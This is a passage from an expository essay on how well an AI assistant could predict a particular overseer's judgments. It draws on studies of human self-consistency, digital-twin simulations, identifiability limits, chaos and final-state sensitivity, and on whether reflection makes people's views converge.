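Suppose an operator gives her usual answer to a question with probability *p*, independently each time. Her answers on two occasions match if both are usual or both are unusual, which happens with probability

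*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

With *p* = 0.86, about the average for the hard kidney cases, this is 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76, so she agrees with herself only about 76% of the time. A forecaster who always predicts her usual answer is right 86% of the time. This is more accurate than predicting that she will repeat her last answer, because that answer might not have been her usual one.

The forecaster can't be right more than 86% of the time unless something indicates in advance which days will be unusual. An AI company whose assistant is already right 86% of the time on such questions might spend a lot of money on a smarter model and see no improvement. Forecasts that give probabilities are also limited, and their best possible expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*).

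| How often she gives her usual answer | How often two of her answers match | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 0.01 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.05 |
| 86% | 76% | 0.12 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The table also helps in comparing studies that measure different things. The 86% for kidney choices is how often people gave their usual answer (the left-hand column), while the 90% for fingerprint examiners is the share of decisions that matched on two occasions (the middle column). For a question with two possible answers, 90% agreement means giving the usual answer about 95% of the time. The examiners were therefore a good deal more consistent than people making hard kidney choices, even though 86% and 90% look similar.

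The 76% figure applies to one person whose *p* is exactly 0.86. In a group with the same average *p*, where some people always give the same answer and others waver, average self-agreement is higher by twice the variance of *p*. For one of the hard kidney cases, the average *p* was 86.4% with a standard deviation of 14.4 points, which raises average self-agreement from about 76% to about 81%. A forecaster who knows each person's usual answer would still be right about 86% of the time on average.

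For an operator's whole workload, the ceiling depends on how many of her questions are close. If nine requests in ten are easy, with *p* = 0.995, and the tenth is close, with *p* = 0.86, the best possible accuracy is

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.86 ≈ 98%.

An assistant could have an excellent record under these conditions and still be wrong about one close request in seven.

The ceiling depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the operator sleeps badly one night in five, and approves a certain kind of request 98% of the time after a good night but 38% of the time after a bad one. She approves 86% overall, so a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 86% of the time. A forecaster who knows how she slept can predict no after the bad nights, and will be right about 91% of the time.

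It is unclear how much an assistant could gain this way with real people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention that tiredness, alcohol and a smelly trash can might sway a moral judgment, but for each they also cite a study that casts doubt on the effect. Their own experiment did not record such circumstances. A well-informed assistant could predict many unusual answers if they mostly come from a few large causes, but if they come from thousands of tiny ones, it could only estimate how likely an unusual answer is.

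### Could the cause be chaos?

None of these studies shows that small differences grow in people's thinking. If the drift-diffusion model ran twice with the same noise from slightly different starting points, the gap between the two runs would stay the same until one reached a verdict. So people could produce every percentage above without being chaotic, though the percentages don't rule out chaos either.

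One way to investigate why people's answers change is to vary the time between asking a question and asking it again. The table shows what to expect from three possible causes, each acting alone.

| | Noise in each answer | Slow drift in her views | Chaos that acts over days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement after an hour | Already at its full level | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Disagreement after a month | No higher | Higher, and perhaps still rising | At its full level |
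| Result of making a deliberate change ten times smaller | A smaller effect | A smaller effect | The same effect, but later |

The best evidence on timing comes from the fingerprint examiners. Before comparing a print, they decided whether it was clear enough to identify someone. Some examiners saw the same print twice during the original test, a median of seven days apart, and their two decisions differed 7.8% of the time. In the retest seven months later, decisions differed 10.3% of the time, so most of the variability was already present after about a week.

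That looks like noise with perhaps a little drift. If an operator's quick verdicts behave the same way, an assistant could predict her answer seven months from now almost as well as her answer next week. But the two figures come from somewhat different groups of examiners and prints, and shared professional standards may keep examiners' judgments steady. An operator's views about patient privacy could change more in seven months than an examiner's idea of a clear print.

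Other researchers could fill in more of the curve from existing data. Many of the kidney cases came up twice in one session, so the data should show how much people disagree with themselves after a few minutes. In the study of dilemmas, they could compare the first session with the third. If noise were the only cause of changed answers, answers two weeks apart would match as often as answers one week apart.

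But timing alone can't show whether inconsistent answers come from chaos or noise. Estimates of how quickly errors double in the brain range from a few milliseconds to half a second. Chaos that fast would have its full effect before anyone could repeat a question, so it would look exactly like noise. If answers differ more as the gap between them grows, that would not prove chaos either, since people learn things and their opinions drift. They may also remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more consistent over short gaps than they are.

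Varying the size of a deliberate change is a sharper test of whether noise or chaos causes the variability. The friendlier email raised the chance of a yes on a balanced question from 50% to 55%. If noise causes the variability, an email with a tenth of the influence should raise it to about 50.5%, and waiting won't make the effect bigger. If chaos causes it, the effect of a small change grows with time. Suppose the operator's leaning runs from 0 to 100, and small differences in it double every day while she thinks the request over. A change that moves her by one point on Monday has moved her by 64 points six days later. A change of a tenth of a point also reaches 64 points, but takes about 3.3 days longer.

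Nobody can see what she would have decided without the email. With noise this doesn't matter much, because researchers can give the email to half of a large group and compare the averages. But with chaos, the email would push some people toward yes and others toward no, and these effects could cancel out in the averages, as may have happened with the extra spikes in the mouse experiment.

A workable experiment would therefore compare people with themselves. Participants would think about a hard case for a week and record their leaning each day. Some months later, when they had forgotten most of the details, they would do it again with a disguised version of the same case. For one group, the researchers would make the two weeks as alike as possible, with the same documents in the same order at the same time of day. They would introduce a small difference on the first day for a second group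 and a larger one for a third. If a participant's two records differ as much on the first day as they ever do, no matter how closely the weeks match, the cause is probably noise. If the records start close together and then separate, and closer matching delays the separation, small differences are growing.

Even this experiment might miss chaos. Any two weeks in a person's life differ in ways that researchers can't control, and an argument at home is probably a bigger disturbance than any they would introduce on purpose. They could detect growth only in differences larger than the uncontrolled ones.

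The existing studies measured quick judgments. Participants took about ten seconds over each kidney choice, and nobody asked them to think about the choices between sessions. The results are therefore more relevant to the verdict an operator would give now than to the one she would reach after a week's thought, because a small difference at the start of the week has much more time to affect her conclusion.

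The hospital's assistant could run the timing part of the test on its operator. With her permission, it could occasionally repeat an old request among new ones, after an hour, a week or several months, and record whether she gives the same answer. A few dozen repeats would give it a rough idea of how consistent she is on close questions and whether her answers are drifting.

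## How accurately can AI models predict a particular person?

Researchers ask language models to answer questions as particular people would, then compare the models' answers with those people's real answers. This measures how close today's AI comes to the limit that people's own inconsistency places on how accurate predictions can be.

To predict a person's answers, researchers usually give a model material from that person, such as an interview, answers to hundreds of survey questions, or social media posts. They put this material in the prompt, add a new question, and instruct the model to answer as that person would. This method requires no special training, and the result is often called a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin a "lossy representation" because no set of inputs fully captures a person. Researchers can also fine-tune a model (train it further)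 on other people's answers to the questions they want to predict.

### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of them about their life and opinions for about two hours. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family), took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

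In the 2024 version of the paper, simulations built from the interviews predicted survey answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The November 2026 revision used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and more kinds of input. The table shows the revised survey results. The last column divides each figure by 79.5%, the share of answers that participants repeated.

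| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| Interview and survey, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% |

Predictions based on a person's age, gender, race and politics were barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interviews helped much more, partly because the model could draw ordinary inferences from them. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Park and colleagues excluded 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, so the model could not copy those answers.

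More of the same material added little. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The interviews and surveys did not help predict choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on both were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for every participant would have been off by 0.28, while the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 from one occasion to the next. Apparently, what people said about themselves did little to predict what they did with money at stake. This matters for an overseer, whose verdicts also have consequences, though sharing money with strangers is a different kind of decision.

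After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the authors co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

### Why 100% is not the upper limit

Dividing a model's accuracy by participants' self-consistency avoids penalizing it for missing answers that people don't reliably repeat. But the resulting percentages make the predictions look better than they are, because always guessing the most common answer already scores 75%. Combining interview and survey data closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency.

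A perfect forecaster could also score more than 100%. For the operator who gives her usual answer 86% of the time but agrees with herself only 76% of the time, the forecaster would score 86/76, or about 113%.

On the social survey, participants contradicted their earlier answers 20.5% of the time. A forecaster who repeated those earlier answers would therefore be wrong 20.5% of the time, and one who knew each person's usual answers should do at least as well. A single forecast can't match two different answers, so every contradiction means at least one miss in two attempts. The forecaster's error rate therefore can't be less than half of 20.5%, or about 10%.

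The best possible accuracy is thus between 79.5% and 90%, unless the forecaster knows something about the particular day that makes an unusual answer likely. The combined simulation's accuracy is 72.8%, about 7 to 17 percentage points below that limit.

### Digital twins in unfamiliar studies

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions, along with digital twins built from most of those answers. They tested the twins on the remaining questions, which came mainly from classic experiments on decision-making. Their measure of accuracy gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, predicting 6 when the person said 5 scores 83%.

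The twins scored 71.7%, about 88% of the 81.7% that people's own repeated answers scored. But random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% of people's self-consistency. Some of the twins' errors were large. One question described a flu with a 10% chance of killing the patient and a vaccine with a 5% chance. About 45% of people refused the vaccine both times they were asked, but only 4% of the twins did.

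For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Across these studies, twins with a person's full record, including hundreds of answers, scored 74.8% for accuracy, barely higher than the 74.6% for twins with only 14 demographic facts. A model with no information about the person scored 73.4%.

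The full record was more useful for ranking people. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for twins based on demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two similar people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, which is off by one point each time. Twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5, which is also off by one point each time but correctly shows which person feels less in control.

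These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, who gained about 12 percentage points over demographics. Park and colleagues used a newer model, which may explain part of the difference, although Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. The type of question probably matters more. Park and colleagues' model could predict one survey answer from a person's other answers to the same survey, while many of the 19 new studies put people in situations unlike anything in their records. Park and colleagues also found no gain on the economic games, which were unlike the interviews. The hospital's assistant may therefore be good at predicting the operator's verdicts on routine requests but much worse on new kinds of requests.

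### Guessing the typical person

A model can be fairly accurate while capturing little about any particular person. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from the Twin-2K-500 data with several other models. Average accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%. But when they tested, question by question, whether the twins captured differences between people, most correlations were below 0.30. On about half of the tasks, the correlations were within the range expected from random answers.

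In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. For openness to experience, which the questionnaire scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average. Drawing scores at random from the general population's distribution would have been off by 0.68, so the posts seem to have helped. But two smaller models that saw no posts were off by only 0.47.

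GPT-4's errors were also very uneven. It was off by about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, but by about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most users were quite open, so a high guess worked well for the majority. The models in this study are old or small, and newer ones may do better. Still, the average error can be low even when predictions for unusual people are poor, and overseers with unusual views most need an assistant that models them individually.

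### Do simulated answers vary enough?

Simulated answers usually vary less from person to person than real ones. In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, simulated answers had a smaller standard deviation than real answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. In the survey by Park and colleagues, simulated answers based on demographics had 70% of the standard deviation of real answers, and those based on interviews and surveys had 87%.

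*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found an especially large difference between simulated and real people in South Korea. When asked for their top two choices on policy questions, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair 46–47% of the time, while two real people did so only 4–8% of the time.

Predictions can vary less than a person's actual judgments and still be the best guesses. If an operator approves 70% of a certain kind of request, the best guess is yes every time, even though her verdicts vary. The lack of variation becomes a problem when someone treats simulated answers as a sample of what a person might say.

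If an assistant asks a twin of its operator the same question 50 times, how much the answers vary depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, the twin would give nearly the same answer every time, even if the real operator was undecided. The figures above don't show how serious this problem is, because they compare different people with each other, while the assistant needs to know how much one person's answers vary.

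### Do simulations change their minds as people do?

An approval-directed agent has to predict what its overseer would say after some thought, so it needs to know how her views would change. Several studies from 2026 suggest that language models are poor at this.

Jang and colleagues used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, 57.0% favored finishing them at the start, 59.3% did after studying the issue, and 59.2% did after a three-day discussion session. The researchers then used six language models to simulate 498 citizens, each based on a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party.

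The share in favor at the start ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After three rounds of simulated debate, most of the simulated citizens favored stopping construction under all six models. The debate seems to have contributed little, because the results were similar when each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier remarks. However, this was a hard test because the models had only five facts about each person.

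*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used language models to simulate 526 voters who had taken part in an American deliberation event in 2019. The real voters became less hostile to the other party by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After reading balanced policy briefings, the voters simulated by three of the models became less hostile by 1.04 to 1.42 points. Those simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile by 0.50 points, and those simulated by DeepSeek V3 hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because the real voters also discussed the issues with each other.

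The researchers then replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. In both models they tested this way, hostility fell by 0.75 points, more than three times the drop among the real voters. So when a simulated person changes an answer after reading an argument, the argument may not be the reason.

Both studies compared groups, but *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) looked at individuals. It used an earlier experiment in which 341 people rated how far they believed a political statement, saw other people's ratings, and could then revise their own. Twelve openly available models, given each person's demographics and personality scores, predicted the revisions only weakly. Most of the models also moved toward other people's opinions more than the participants did.

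None of these studies tests whether a model can predict the moral or policy judgment a particular person reaches after days of thought. The kidney studies predicted individual moral choices, but people made those choices in seconds. Such a test would be useful because researchers are already examining digital twins as stand-ins for citizens in democratic decisions, as in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026).

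### When one record fits two explanations

Even an operator who never contradicts herself can be unpredictable. Suppose she has approved every request for data without names and refused every request for data with names. She may object to names themselves, or to anything that would let a reader identify a patient. Both explanations fit her past verdicts, because only names could have identified patients in those requests. But they imply different verdicts on a data set that omits names and includes unusual medical histories that could identify someone. More requests of the old kind would not show which explanation is right.

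*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a mathematical version of this point. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, two of which naturally have good blood pressure. An observer knows how often each treatment has worked and that the AI has learned this correctly.

Suppose that every patient also starts taking a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The AI's choice depends on what it believes the drug will do for the other three kinds of patient, who have never had good blood pressure. The table shows two sets of beliefs that fit the past equally well.

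| Situation | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients with good blood pressure | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All other past patients | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Everyone takes the drug, under one set of beliefs | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Everyone takes the drug, under the other set of beliefs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Whether the AI would choose A or B depends on which of two sets of beliefs it has, and the observer can't tell which from its past behavior.

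Bellot and colleagues also calculate how much the record does reveal. The smallest advantage that B could have over A in the new situation is

P_B(good blood pressure and healthy) + P_A(good blood pressure and ill) − 1,

where P_B and P_A are the probabilities among past patients who received B and A. Here this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Because the result is negative, the observer can't rule out that the AI prefers A. In this example, it could be positive only if more than half of past patients had good blood pressure, so the new situation would have to be common in the record already.

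If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, the record doesn't rule out any possibilities. Observing the AI in several different environments narrows them down.

Bellot and colleagues wrote their theorems with AI agents in mind. They assume that the agent has accurate beliefs about familiar situations and chooses whatever it expects to work best, and that an observer can see how well each outcome serves the agent's goals. People often don't fit this description, so the theorems don't apply directly to an overseer. But relaxing the assumptions generally leaves more explanations that fit the record, which makes prediction harder. An assistant also has a good deal of general information about people, though. It could reasonably guess that the operator cares about whether patients can be identified rather than about names as such, but it might be wrong.

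This limit differs from chaos. A single past verdict on a similar data set could reveal which explanation is right, while better measurements of the operator's brain might not.

### How much of the error is the model's?

The reasoning behind the range for the best possible accuracy also gives a rough way to divide up the error. The best forecaster's error should be between half and all of people's disagreement with themselves. The same holds for average distances on a scale, which researchers used to measure error in the economic games and in Twin-2K-500.

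| Test | People's disagreement with themselves | Simulation's error | Share due to people's own variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey, from interview and survey | 20.5% | 27.2% | 38–75% |
| Economic games, from interview and survey | 21% | 29% | 36–72% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 18.3% | 28.3% | 32–65% |

In these tests, people's own variability accounts for between about a third and three-quarters of the error. The rest comes from the model or from missing information about the person. These are averages, and the split can be very different for a single question. In the vaccine example, the share of people who refused was almost the same both times, so the twins' much lower refusal rate was almost entirely due to model error.

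The hospital's assistant could make the same estimate for its operator. Suppose she contradicts herself on 24% of close questions when asked again, and the assistant mispredicts 30% of them. Her variability would then account for 12 to 24 of those 30 percentage points. A better model or better information about her could remove the other 6 to 18.

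## Does reflection bring people's judgments together or drive them apart?

Hours or days of thought could make a person's judgment easier or harder to predict. Chance differences in mood and wording sway quick answers. If reflection reduces their effect, an AI might predict an operator's view next month better than her view this afternoon. If reflection increases their effect, the prediction gets worse the longer she thinks.

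### Three rules for an evening of thinking

Let *x* be the operator's leaning on whether to release the data set, from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly for), and suppose that each evening of reflection changes *x* by a fixed rule. Suppose also that two copies of her start with leanings that differ by 0.01, perhaps because one read a slightly friendlier email, and that both then reflect according to the same rule.

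Under one possible rule, she moves halfway toward 0.7 each evening, so the new *x* is (*x* + 0.7)/2. The gap between the copies halves every time and is below 0.0001 after seven evenings. Even two operators who start at opposite ends of the scale are within 0.001 of each other after ten evenings. A forecaster who knows this rule doesn't need to know where the operator started, and the forecast improves with each evening of reflection.

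Another rule doubles *x* and folds anything above 1 back into the scale, so that 1.2 becomes 0.8. An operator might follow this rule by pushing each argument twice as far as the night before and retreating when it leads to an absurd conclusion. The gap between the two copies grows from 0.01 to 0.64 in six evenings, and a seventh doubling would make it larger than the whole scale. After that, knowing one copy's position is almost no help in predicting the other's.

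A third rule replaces *x* with 3*x*² − 2*x*³. It leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged, and moves other values below ½ toward 0 and those above ½ toward 1. She therefore ends with a firm no if she starts below ½ and a firm yes if she starts above it. The table shows the gap between the copies under each rule.

| Evenings | Halving | Doubling, from 0.30 and 0.31 | Two end points, from 0.30 and 0.31 | Two end points, from 0.495 and 0.505 |
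|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.034 |
| 6 | under 0.001 | 0.64 | under 0.001 | 0.11 |
| 14 | under 0.001 | 0.16 | under 0.001 | 1.00 |

The copies that double their differences are fairly close again on the fourteenth evening, but only by chance. With two end points, the gap between two copies matters only if they start on opposite sides of the ridge. The copies that start at 0.30 and 0.31 both reach a firm no, while those that start at 0.495 and 0.505 end in complete disagreement.

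Even under a rule that shrinks every gap, the outcome can depend on the order in which people hear arguments as they think. Suppose that an argument for release moves the operator halfway to 1 and an argument against moves her halfway to 0. If she starts at 0.5 and hears the argument for release first, she goes to 0.75 and then 0.375. In the other order, she goes to 0.25 and then 0.625. The order makes a difference of 0.25 wherever she starts. If she hears the two arguments in the same order every day, her leaning at the end of the day settles at one third if the argument against release comes last, and at two thirds if it comes first.

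This is path dependence, which means that the end point depends on the order or circumstances of the steps that led to it. It isn't chaos, because no small error has grown. A forecaster would learn more from the operator's schedule, which shows the order and circumstances of those steps, than from a scan of her brain.

### When the boundary is complicated

The rule with two end points seems the most like ordinary reflection, because people usually reach a view and stop. Philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" for the state someone reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that an AI that keeps modifying itself will probably settle into such a state, in which its core preferences hardly change. Under the doubling rule, almost no starting view ever settles, so the rule is a poor model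 of someone who will eventually sign a release form or refuse to.

A stable end point can still be hard to predict. Physicists call such an end point an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it its basin. If a single ridge at ½ separates two basins, a forecaster who knows the operator's leaning to within ε is unsure of the outcome only when that leaning is within ε of the ridge. If all starting views are equally common, a fraction 2ε of cases are uncertain, so reducing ε by a factor of ten reduces the number of uncertain cases by the same factor.

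Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that many systems are much less forgiving. They found that nonlinear systems with several attractors commonly require very accurate starting data before anyone can reliably predict where they will end up, a problem they called final-state sensitivity. They measured it by how the uncertain share of starting points, *f*, depends on the error ε:

*f*(ε) ∝ ε^α.

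A simple boundary has α = 1. A fractal boundary, which shows new detail at every magnification, has α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, ten times the precision still leaves 10^(−0.2), or about 63%, of the uncertain cases. The table's values hold if *f* is exactly 2ε for the simple boundary and exactly ε^0.2 for the fractal one.

| Error in the starting view | Uncertain share, simple boundary | Uncertain share, fractal boundary with α = 0.2 |
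|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 40% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 16% |
| 0.00001 | 0.002% | 10% |

In a made-up example of how such a boundary can arise, the scale of leanings is divided into 32 equal strips. If the operator's leaning falls in one of 16 strips, she decides that evening. Eight of these strips lead to yes and eight to no, and the two kinds are intermixed. If her leaning falls in any of the other 16, she stays undecided, and the rule stretches that strip over the whole scale for the next evening. Half of all undecided operators therefore decide each evening, while a small difference between two who stay undecided grows 32-fold. A forecaster needs 32 times the precision to see one evening further ahead, which resolves half of the remaining cases, so α = 0.2, because 32^(−0.2) = ½.

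The same reasoning gives a formula for models of this kind. Let the undecided share after *n* rounds be e^(−κ*n*), and let errors grow as e^(λ*n*). An error of ε fills the scale after *n* = ln(1/ε)/λ rounds. The forecaster can't call the cases that are still undecided by then, and their share is

e^(−κ*n*) = ε^(κ/λ), so α = κ/λ.

The exponent is the rate at which people settle divided by the rate at which errors grow. An operator whose thinking is briefly chaotic may still be predictable if she settles quickly enough.

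A Lyapunov exponent averaged over a long time would miss this kind of unpredictability, which occurs only while the overseer is making up her mind. Once she has settled, small differences shrink, so the average would be negative and suggest that there was no chaos.

McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. Pelikan (1985), in *A dynamical meaning of fractal dimension*, described the resulting sensitivity in terms of the boundary's dimension. If it takes *N* numbers to describe a starting state and the boundary has dimension *D*, then α is *N* − *D*. For example, a boundary of dimension 1.8 in a space of two variables gives α = 0.2.

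These results are about equations and may not apply to a person thinking about a data set. One reason is that chance events during the week blur any detail in the boundary that is finer than their own effects. Below that scale, knowing her starting view more precisely doesn't improve the forecast, and the forecaster can only give probabilities. Another is that in physical systems that lose energy and come to rest, the boundary often gets simpler under magnification, so added precision eventually helps more than it seems to at first. An operator who thinks alone until she is tired of the question might resemble such a system, but one who gets new emails about it every morning probably doesn't.

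Researchers could look for final-state sensitivity by changing what people read at the start of a week's reflection and counting how many final verdicts flip. Suppose a large change flips 20% of them. A change a tenth the size should flip about 2% if the boundary is simple, but about 13% if α is 0.2. Researchers would first have to subtract the verdicts that flip even when the reading stays the same, and with people that number may be large.

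### Spread and muddle

Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in 2004, when he distinguished spread, which is unpredictability, from muddle, which is self-contradiction. An example of spread is a person who has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. She is muddled if she wouldn't want the banana once she had it but would complain if she didn't get one.

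A person's wishes can be muddled and still perfectly predictable. The hospital's assistant might predict with certainty that its operator will regret the release if it shares the data and resent the delay if it doesn't. A better forecast wouldn't help, because her wishes themselves conflict.

Yudkowsky thought that reflection could increase or decrease spread. Someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may carry that uncertainty into hundreds or millions of later decisions. But someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might find that a kinder version of herself would predictably move to Australia. In the terms of the table above, the first person is near a ridge, while the second person's two options both lie in the basin of a third.

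He applied the same thought to his own proposal. Different starting definitions of what people want might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", or all to roughly the same place. He accepted that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could affect the result, and he didn't mind as long as every end point was good. His acceptance depends on that condition, and nothing in the mathematics of attractors supports it.

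His advice when spread is wide was to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely". He also wanted the AI to require much more predictability before acting on people's behalf than before holding back.

He nevertheless expected a good deal of agreement. He thought some disagreements come from different guesses about facts, and more knowledge would remove them. Others come from poor solutions to problems, which better thinking would improve, or from impulses that people would rather not have. He also argued that when everyone's wishes are added up, hatreds cancel out because each side of a conflict hates the other, while goodwill toward everyone accumulates.

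The argument about facts is the most convincing. Suppose one of the operator's colleagues thinks there is a 10% chance that an outsider could identify a patient from the data, and another thinks the chance is 90%. They run three independent tests, and each gives a result that is ten times as likely if identification is possible as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the first colleague's odds go from 1:9 to about 111:1, and the second's from 9:1 to 9,000:1. Their probabilities become 99.1% and 99.99%, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to less than one.

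This works because both colleagues agree on what the test results mean. They have no similar test for how much risk to a patient is worth accepting for a new treatment. On that question, they might disagree as much as before, even after seeing the same evidence.

Combining many people's wishes doesn't help an assistant that has only one overseer. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposition, but unable to say how any particular person would answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise proposes acting only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably be the same. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, and that could be settled even if much else is not. The hospital's assistant can't average across people in this way, because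 it needs one person's answer to one question.

A reader commenting on *CEV*, an online post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, argued that agreement gets harder the further one extrapolates, and proposed first finding what people have in common and then extrapolating that. The order can matter under the rule with two end points. If three people have leanings of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9, their average is 0.6, which reflection turns into a firm yes. But if each person reflects separately, two reach a firm no, so the majority is against.

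### What happens when people reconsider

Experiments give some idea of which rule people follow, though none has tracked a verdict through a week of thought. Some of them study order effects, in which people judge a case differently depending on which case they saw before it. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes these effects as well established in research on moral judgment. If reflection worked like the halving rule, practiced thinkers should mostly have stopped showing them.

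Reflection apparently hasn't freed professional philosophers from order effects, in which people judge cases differently depending on the order they see them in. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman studied these effects in philosophers in 2012. Their 2015 follow-up, which *Fallible but improvable* (2026) cites, reported in its title that philosophers' biased judgments persist "despite training, expertise and reflection". This doesn't show that reflection magnifies order effects.

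*Fallible but improvable* reports a more hopeful result. In its main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The two cases in each pair were morally equivalent, so a consistent person should have rated them the same. In the first round, people rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs. They then rated all the cases again. One group saw the cases one at a time, as before, and another saw the two cases in each pair side by side. A third group also saw them side by side, but first reviewed their earlier answers and said whether these were consistent.

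The researchers added up the differences within the five pairs to give each person an inconsistency score from 0 to 25.

| | One at a time | Side by side | Side by side, after a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inconsistency, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average inconsistency, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Inconsistent pairs that people fully resolved | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Inconsistent pairs that people left unchanged | 37% | 25% | 29% |

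People became more consistent in every group. Among the 861 participants in the first two groups, the average person's score fell by 38% when the cases appeared side by side and by 23% when they appeared one at a time. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant but fairly small compared with the variation between people. The further improvement from the prompt was not significant. Some of the advantage of the side-by-side layout may have come from participants guessing that the researchers wanted matching answers, but that wouldn't explain why people who saw the cases one at a time also improved.

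The side-by-side group's average score fell to about 58% of its starting value in one round, close to the halving rule. It would be risky to assume the trend would continue in further rounds, because people left many inconsistencies in place even after acknowledging them. They may have been attached to both answers.

Greater consistency within each person doesn't imply greater agreement between people. Suppose two people both rate one case 2 and its twin 5. After reconsidering, one gives both cases a 2 and the other gives both a 5. Each person's inconsistency has fallen from 3 to 0, but the two used to agree completely and now differ by three points on both cases. The inconsistency score doesn't capture this because it measures only the difference between one person's ratings of the two cases. A desire to treat like cases alike could therefore create the kind of ridge that makes a final verdict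 hard to predict.

Whether people reflect alone or with others may affect where their judgments end up. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people, reported in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* In both, people spotted inconsistencies in others' judgments more readily than in their own. Talking with the privacy lawyer over lunch might therefore help the operator notice a conflict in her views that she would have missed in a week alone with the file.

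Other experiments have tested whether thinking pushes people in a particular direction. PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports three experiments in which some participants thought about their reasons and others relied on intuition. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, but its other effects were inconsistent. It made people weigh costs and benefits more in one experiment but not in the other two. It increased their preference for acting in one experiment, for not acting in another, and for neither in the third.

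A forecaster could use a reliable shift toward norms. But an average shift doesn't show whether people's judgments are getting closer together. If two people give ratings of 3 and 5 and both move up by one point, they are still two points apart.

Group deliberation raises the same problem. In the South Korean poll on nuclear reactors, the share in favor of finishing them barely moved during the three-day discussion, but many participants could have changed their minds without changing the overall share. Because the poll was a single event, it also can't show whether a second group of similar citizens, given the same briefing, would have reached the same result.

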